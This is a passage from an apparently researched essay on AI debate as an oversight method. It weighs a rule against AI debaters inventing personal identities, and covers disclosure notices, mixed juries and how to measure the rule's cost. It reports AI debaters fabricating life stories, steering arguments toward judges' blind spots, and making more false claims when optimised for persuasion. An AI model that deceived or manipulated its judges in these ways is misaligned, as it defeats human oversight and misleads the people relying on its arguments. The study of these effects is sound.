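| Notice | Average shift towards the policy, out of 100 points |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
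| The text is AI-generated | 13.1 |
| The text is AI-generated, plus the chatbot's instructions to persuade | 6.3 |

The AI label alone had no measurable effect, and the researchers could rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI system, including at least 98% of those who saw no label. The longer notice roughly halved the shift. People who saw it mentally argued back more and were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them.

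This bears on the advice to tell a judge beforehand that both debaters are AI systems with assigned sides. Disclosing the assigned sides probably matters more than disclosing that the debaters are AI, because a judge who learns only that a debater is an AI may still take its case as an impartial assessment.

I doubt the effect would be nearly as large in a debate. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier research in which disclosure added little when the intent to persuade was already obvious, and it is fairly obvious when two speakers defend opposite answers. Their chatbot was also instructed to conceal its goal, which the longer notice revealed, so some of the reduction may have been a reaction to the concealment. The chatbot persuaded mainly with facts, so the experiment doesn't show whether a warning weakens identity signals.

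A general warning can also backfire. Suppose a judge starts out 70% sure of the wrong answer because their party supports it, and the debate contains good evidence that should multiply the odds of the right answer by four. Without a warning, the judge ends up 63% sure of the right answer. If a warning makes them discount everything, so the same evidence only doubles the odds, they end up 46% sure and still vote with their party. A narrower notice would avoid some of this. It could say that the debaters' sides were assigned at random, that neither debater has a personal history or a party, and that the judge should weigh the evidence as usual.

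### Mixed juries

The remaining option is to change who judges the debate. In the abstract for the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) argues that debaters can steer a debate towards a judge's blind spots, and proposes a jury of several people as a partial remedy. According to the abstract, a jury helps when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated but can make things worse when they share a bias.

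The argument rests on the Condorcet jury theorem. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states the theorem for jurors who choose between two options, have the same better-than-even chance of being right, and don't influence each other. Under these conditions, a majority is more reliable than a single juror. If each of seven jurors has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 71% of the time.

Now suppose, in this invented example, that the debater with the wrong answer sends a signal that appeals to party A and lowers its members' chance of being right to 40%. The outcome then depends on how party B reacts.

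| Jury of seven | Effect of the signal on the Bs | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Seven As | None present | 29% |
| Four As, three Bs | Puts them off, so 80% are right | 66% |
| Three As, four Bs | Puts them off, so 80% are right | 79% |
| Four As, three Bs | None, so 60% are right | 47% |

A jury of seven As does worse than a single A, who would be right 40% of the time, because voting amplifies their shared bias. The mixed juries stay close to 71% accuracy as long as the signal repels the Bs about as much as it attracts the As. In the last row the Bs are indifferent to the signal, and mixing the jury no longer protects the verdict. A party label may well divide a jury, but a hint that the speaker is a parent might please almost everyone.

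AI juries seem especially prone to shared errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three small models was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single model at judging whether answers were correct, because the strongest judges mostly made the same mistakes.

Mixing models may help when judges discuss a case. In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven different AI judges from 58.3% to 64.3%, while accuracy fell slightly for panels of seven copies of one model, a drop that could be chance. The mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so it isn't clear whether the models or the personas made the difference.

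Discussion risks leading jurors to follow the majority. In panels made up of copies of one model, judges who were alone or outnumbered gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, while the reverse was true in mixed panels. Requiring three copies to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Separate votes seem safer for human juries, which gained from voting after a debate but not from further discussion.

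The theorem requires a right answer for the jurors to find, and political and moral questions may not have one. A mixed jury's majority is then closer to a compromise between its members' values, but the votes are still useful to the experimenter. If the As and the Bs vote along party lines whatever the debaters write, the position is probably deciding the verdict. If adding a suspected signal to an otherwise identical argument moves only one party's jurors, the experimenter has found a signal that works on that party, even if no one can point to the words that break a rule.

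## What does the rule cost in argument quality?

A rule against identity claims could make debates worse. A debater that can't write "as a veteran" has one less way to make its case, and weaker arguments may lead judges to worse verdicts, even when no debater is falsely claiming to share the judge's identity. The loss is probably small in most debates, because an AI debater has no experiences to leave out. It may be larger when the judge distrusts the debater's facts, or when one side's case depends on people whose stories nobody has recorded.

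### Three parts of a good argument

Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, surveyed theories of argument going back to Aristotle and sorted their criteria into three parts:

- *Cogency* means that the premises are believable and relevant, and that together they give enough support for the conclusion.
- *Effectiveness* means that the argument persuades its audience. It depends partly on credibility and emotional appeal, and partly on clear language, a suitable style and a sensible order.
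- *Reasonableness* means that the argument helps to settle the issue in a way the audience can accept, which includes answering the objections its author could have anticipated.

Identity claims mostly help an argument persuade. "As a veteran" adds to the speaker's credibility, and a memory of a town emptying out appeals to emotion. Wachsmuth and colleagues had three annotators score 304 short texts from debate websites. Overall quality correlated strongly with cogency (0.84) and reasonableness (0.86), but less with credibility (0.52) and emotional appeal (0.30). So the rule seems to restrict aspects of an argument that matter less to its overall quality. However, 235 of the texts got the middle score for emotional appeal, which left few in which emotion could have made a difference.

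Wachsmuth and colleagues define credibility as making the author "worthy of credence". An invented war record only makes the author look worthy, so a rater who gives extra marks for credibility because of it is counting a successful deception as quality.

### The same passage in three versions

Here is an invented turn from the "no" side of the debate about military bases:

> I grew up in a base town. When the base closed, my father was out of work for two years, and by spring half my class had moved away. In one county that lost its base, unemployment rose from 5% to 11% within a year, according to Labor Department figures. Congress should keep such bases open until their towns have another large employer.

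With reported testimony, the first two sentences become:

> Ruth Keller, whose father repaired trucks at a base, told a 2019 county hearing that he was out of work for two years after the base closed and that half her class had moved away by spring.

The last version consists only of the two sentences about unemployment and Congress, without the memory or the witness. The table gives a rough assessment of each version, assuming the figures and the witness are real.

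| Version | Cogency | Effectiveness | Reasonableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented memory | Rests on the county figures alone | Probably highest, if the judge believes the memory | Lowest, because the opponent can't check the memory |
| Reported testimony | Slightly higher, with one family's account added to the figures | Probably in between | Highest, because the opponent can read the hearing and cite other witnesses |
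| Neither | Rests on the county figures alone | Probably lowest | Fairly high, but the judge learns little about what the job losses meant |

The invented memory seems like a richer argument than the bare figures, but it is no more cogent. The debater made up the father's job loss, so reading about it gives the judge no more reason to keep the bases open. This is the main reason to think the rule does little harm to argument quality. It removes 29 words that were never evidence, and a debater with a real witness can restore the same kind of detail with seven more words, which is manageable even under a limit of 100 words a turn.

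All three versions also have weaknesses unrelated to identity. One county may not be typical, its unemployment may have risen for other reasons, and the debater hasn't answered the obvious objection that new employers sometimes move in. Using the 29 words to answer that objection would make a better argument than any of the three.

### What testimony can replace

Reported testimony is a good substitute for showing what an event was like, but a poor one for showing how common it was. The trouble is that the debater chooses the witness. Suppose it searches 50 accounts by families from closed bases for one that describes long unemployment. If 30% of families went through that, it will almost certainly find one. If only 5% did, its chance of finding one is still

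1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

Finding such a witness is therefore only about 1.08 times as likely in the first case as in the second, so the judge can infer almost nothing from it about which case is true. If a program had drawn one account at random, it would have been six times as likely to describe long unemployment in the first case as in the second. An experimenter could have a program draw the witnesses, or ask debaters to state how many accounts they searched. The draft rule already lets debaters describe how they prepared their arguments.

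Some questions of value depend on how bad something is for the people it happens to, rather than how often it happens. Someone who had to leave their school and all their friends at sixteen knows something about how bad that is that an economist may not, and that isn't in budget tables. Lived experience is evidence on such questions, so a rule that kept it out of the debate would lower cogency as well as effectiveness. The draft rule excludes only experiences that the debater claims as its own. Debaters can still cite Ruth Keller's account, which is better evidence than a machine's imitation of it.

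Testimony still loses some of its value when a debater quotes it. A judge could ask a human witness whether her father had turned down other work, but a debater can only quote what she said in 2019. Many experiences also have no source to cite. The people who cleaned the barracks may never have spoken at a hearing or to a reporter, so the source requirement excludes their experiences along with invented ones. The experimenter could keep the requirement but collect testimony before the debate and give both sides the same file.

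This gap can also make the rule harder on one side than the other. Debaters who could otherwise invent as many memories as they like have only the testimony that exists. A closure hurts a few thousand people badly, and some of them will have testified, but nobody gives evidence about the few dollars each taxpayer may save. In this debate the rule would probably favour the "no" side, but where the people harmed are poor, scattered or afraid to speak, it would favour the side arguing against them. Swapping the models' sides doesn't remove the advantage, because it belongs to the position.

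False alarms on turns about veterans would add to the imbalance, because a side that has to avoid the subject loses relevant premises.

### A judge who doubts the facts

*Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts* (Kubin, Puryear and colleagues, 2021) suggests that a personal story would help an honest debater whose judge refuses to believe good figures. When people read or heard actual opponents, personal experience usually earned more respect than facts. Yet when people were asked what would make them respect an opponent's view on a moral issue, 56% mentioned facts and 21% personal experience.

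In one of the 15 studies, 1,565 Americans read about a political opponent who relied on either a real statistic about guns or another participant's real experience with guns. Respect averaged 4.71 with an experience and 4.28 with a statistic, a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations. In another study, 1,897 people read about a Black woman who disagreed with them on gun policy. Respect averaged 4.70 when she gave no reason, 5.05 when she gave facts and 5.40 when she described an experience, so facts raised respect half as much as an experience did.

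Kubin and colleagues favour the explanation that people find it easier to doubt an opponent's facts than an opponent's personal experience. In a study about immigration, participants rated an ordinary person's experience as truer than a scientist's research, and far truer than facts from an ordinary person. People doubted an opponent most when the opponent used facts in a moral disagreement. When they already agreed, or disagreed about a non-moral topic such as blenders, they respected facts as much as experience.

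This is the best evidence that the rule weakens arguments, but it measures respect for a speaker, not agreement with the argument. Kubin and colleagues deliberately did not study persuasion. All of their speakers were also presented as human. A judge who knows that the debater is a program has no suffering to respect, and one who doesn't know would be respecting suffering that never happened. Since either side could invent a childhood in a base town, allowing such stories is unlikely to make verdicts more accurate.

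The honest side can still use someone else's story, but the same research suggests that this earns less respect than telling one's own. Kubin and colleagues varied how close an opponent was to the harm behind their view on guns. Respect averaged 5.08 for people who had suffered themselves, 4.66 for those whose friend or relative had, and 4.21 for those who had only read about a victim. An AI debater is always in the last group. That study didn't test plain facts, but in two similar studies, respect for opponents who used facts averaged 3.95 and 4.40. A debater that quotes Ruth Keller may therefore earn little more respect than one that quotes the Labor Department.

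Still, the judge may believe the witness without respecting the debater. Combining facts with personal experiences also seems to help. *Reducing Political Dehumanization by Pairing Facts With Personal Experiences* (Kubin, Gray and von Sikorski) reports four studies in two countries in which journalists and social media users could increase tolerance while sharing facts about guns or climate policy, if they paired the two. Journalists usually report other people's experiences, which the rule also allows a debater to do. The outcome was again tolerance rather than persuasion.

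### How much persuasion would a ban remove?

The rule probably weakens arguments only a little, at least with the kind of AI persuader that researchers have studied most. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 language models about a political issue. They randomly assigned each model one of eight prompts. One told it to present many facts and pieces of evidence, and another told it to tell stories and share personal experiences, which a language model has to invent.

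A basic prompt that only asked the model to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.34 points out of 100. The information prompt moved them by 10.60 points, and its average advantage across the studies was 2.29 points. The next-best prompt beat the basic one by only 1.37 points, so every other prompt, including storytelling, did at least 0.9 points worse than information. An AI persuader that uses evidence instead of an invented life story could therefore be just as persuasive, and might even be more so.

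The comparison isn't exact. The storytelling prompt covered much more than identity claims, and these conversations had no opponent to challenge a false statistic or an invented childhood story. Participants chatted for nine minutes on average, whereas a debater may have only a few hundred words. An average over many people can also hide that a story would have worked better on a distrustful judge. Later models may respond differently to the same prompts.

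Evidence about human writers is more favourable to stories. Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, trained classifiers to score how story-like a text is and applied them to 963,253 comments on r/ChangeMyView. A comment one standard deviation more story-like than average had 57% higher odds of winning a delta, after controlling for length and differences between users. Deltas are rare, so that would raise a chance of 1.1% to about 1.8%. The result is only a correlation. People may tell stories mainly on topics they know well, and persuade because of that knowledge. Two earlier studies of the forum found that stories made little difference.

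Even if the stories themselves persuade, the ban would leave most of their appeal intact. Nabhani and colleagues found that the story feature most strongly associated with persuasion was curiosity, where the text leaves the reader wondering about something that has already happened. A one-standard-deviation increase in curiosity was associated with 82% higher odds of a delta. Clear, consistent characters who drive the action were associated with only 3% higher odds. A debater can make readers curious about what happened to a town without claiming to have lived there. But the classifiers didn't distinguish first-person stories from others, so the effect of telling a story in the first person remains unknown.

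The same is true of friendly language. *I understand your perspective* found that comments that had changed someone's view on the forum had 84% higher odds of sharing knowledge and 58% higher odds of expressing similarity than comments that had not. One example of similarity, "I'm glad to know we agree on this", expresses a shared opinion, not a shared group, so the draft rule would normally allow it.

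Nearly all replies from three older language models expressed trust in the other person, often by opening with "I understand your perspective". The models offered support far more often than the successful human comments did, and expressed similarity less often. Crowdworkers who compared 100 pairs still judged GPT-3.5's reply more likely to change the poster's mind in 83 of them. They were guessing about someone else's mind, but their choices suggest that a model can seem persuasive using techniques the rule allows. However, the models also scored higher than people on identity language, a category that includes remarks about other people's groups as well as the speaker's own.

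### More facts, and less accurate ones?

A debater trained under the rule will probably replace its invented memories with more facts. Kubin and colleagues coded 137 interviews in which CNN or Fox News hosts questioned guests from the other side. Guests who talked more about personal experience gave fewer facts (r = −0.49), so talking about one seems to leave less time for the other.

That would be an improvement if the facts were true. Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check their models' claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

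| Conversations | Checkable claims | Inaccurate share | Inaccurate claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average condition | 5.6 | 16.0% | about 0.9 |
| Most persuasive conditions | 22.1 | 29.7% | about 6.6 |

The most persuasive conversations contained about seven times as many false claims as the average one. The prompt was partly responsible. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information and 78% of the time otherwise. Selecting for persuasion had a similar but smaller effect. When a second model chose the reply it expected to be most persuasive from at least 12 drafts, two open models became 2.3 points more persuasive and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points. Debate training also rewards persuasion, so it could reduce accuracy in the same way with or without an identity rule.

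Falsehoods may not themselves make an argument more persuasive. Across all the conditions, Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. Telling one model to fabricate information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. A debater under pressure to produce many claims may run out of true ones. If so, a word limit would help by capping the number of claims.

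The effect on accuracy also depends on what the new facts replace. Suppose a turn has four checkable claims, with a 16% error rate, and one invented memory. Counting the memory as one falsehood, the turn contains 1.64 falsehoods on average. If the debater replaces the memory with two more checkable claims and the error rate across all six rises to 20%, the average falls to 1.2. More of the checkable claims are now false, but there are fewer falsehoods in total, and an opponent can look them up. If the error rate rises above about 27%, which is close to the rate in the most persuasive conversations, the replacement increases the total number of falsehoods.

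An experimenter could guard against this by adding a second rule that debaters may use only accurate claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested such a rule on a single persuader. People named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o argued for or against it. About nine in ten of these theories were rated false when fact-checked.

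| GPT-4o's instructions | Shift when arguing for the theory | Shift when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Use only accurate arguments | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% |

Under the rule, the side that was usually right had a slightly smaller effect, a drop that could be due to chance, while the other side lost more than half of its effect. This is the closest available test of what a content rule does to an AI persuader, and it shows that a ban doesn't have to weaken good arguments.

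An identity rule can't be expected to favor the correct side as much as the accuracy rule does. True evidence is easier to find for a true conclusion, but a machine can claim to be a veteran just as easily on either side. The accuracy rule could still leave one side of a debate undefended, because GPT-4o failed to argue for the conspiracy in about 15% of those conversations and often argued against it instead. Many of the misleading arguments that remained took true statements out of context, and only an opponent with enough space can supply that context.

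### How to measure the cost

The basic experiment is to run debates with and without the rule, keeping the questions, models and assigned sides the same, and to show each judge only one version. A third set of debates should have an unrelated rule, such as a ban on rhetorical questions. If that rule lowers quality as much as the identity rule does, the drop comes from the extra instruction, not from losing identity claims. With trained debaters, each condition needs several training runs, because two runs under the same rule can turn out differently.

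When the correct answer is known, the main measure is how often the judge reaches it. The questions should still be politically charged, like the COVID-19 and climate claims that Rahman and colleagues used, because debaters have little reason to pose as, say, a veteran when the topic isn't political. The experimenter needs about 1,400 independent verdicts in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 70% to 65%. A study with 100 verdicts might find no significant difference despite a serious loss, so the experimenter should decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable and test whether the data rule out a larger one.

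Researchers should report each side's win rate separately. If the "yes" side wins 52% of debates without the rule and 46% with it, the rule may be hampering that side, or it may have removed an unfair advantage. Giving both sides a shared file of real testimony would help distinguish these explanations. If the "yes" side's win rate then recovers, it probably fell because that side lacked witnesses.

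Where there is no known answer, raters can compare two turns that argue for the same side and say which is more cogent and which more reasonable. The Bradley-Terry model turns many such choices into scores. It gives each turn a strength γ and assumes that turn *i* beats turn *j* with probability

γ(*i*) ÷ [γ(*i*) + γ(*j*)].

If turns written under the rule win 45% of their comparisons with unrestricted turns, they are about 0.82 times as strong (0.45 ÷ 0.55). There is no need to rate effectiveness, because the judges' verdicts already show who was persuaded.

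The raters have to know that both authors are AI systems, or they may reward the invented veteran. Even then, the identity claim may affect how they judge the reasoning. In the scores that Wachsmuth and colleagues collected, cogency and effectiveness correlated at 0.81, perhaps because good reasoning persuades, or perhaps because raters find it hard to separate the two. The three versions of the Keller passage can be used to check this. The version with the invented memory and the version with neither contain the same evidence, so they should get the same cogency score. If raters score the version with the memory higher, the difference shows how much of any apparent cost of the rule comes from the identity claim rather than from better reasoning.

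Using language models as raters would make the experiment cheaper, but they are only moderately reliable. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, had 12 open models repeat 13,952 comparisons that crowdworkers had made between arguments. The best model agreed with people at a kappa of 0.493. Each pair had only one human rating, so some of the disagreement may be noise in the crowdworkers' ratings. The models rarely changed their answers between runs, but they could still be consistently wrong. One of the prompts also explained credibility as establishing the speaker's authority, which would reward what the rule forbids.

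Human raters also disagree, and some of the disagreement is systematic. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) cites research showing that judgments of arguments vary with people's backgrounds, life experiences and values. Someone who grew up in a base town may find the version without a witness badly incomplete, while an accountant may not think anything is missing. The raters should therefore include people who have lived through the policy, and the experimenter should report their scores separately before averaging them with everyone else's.
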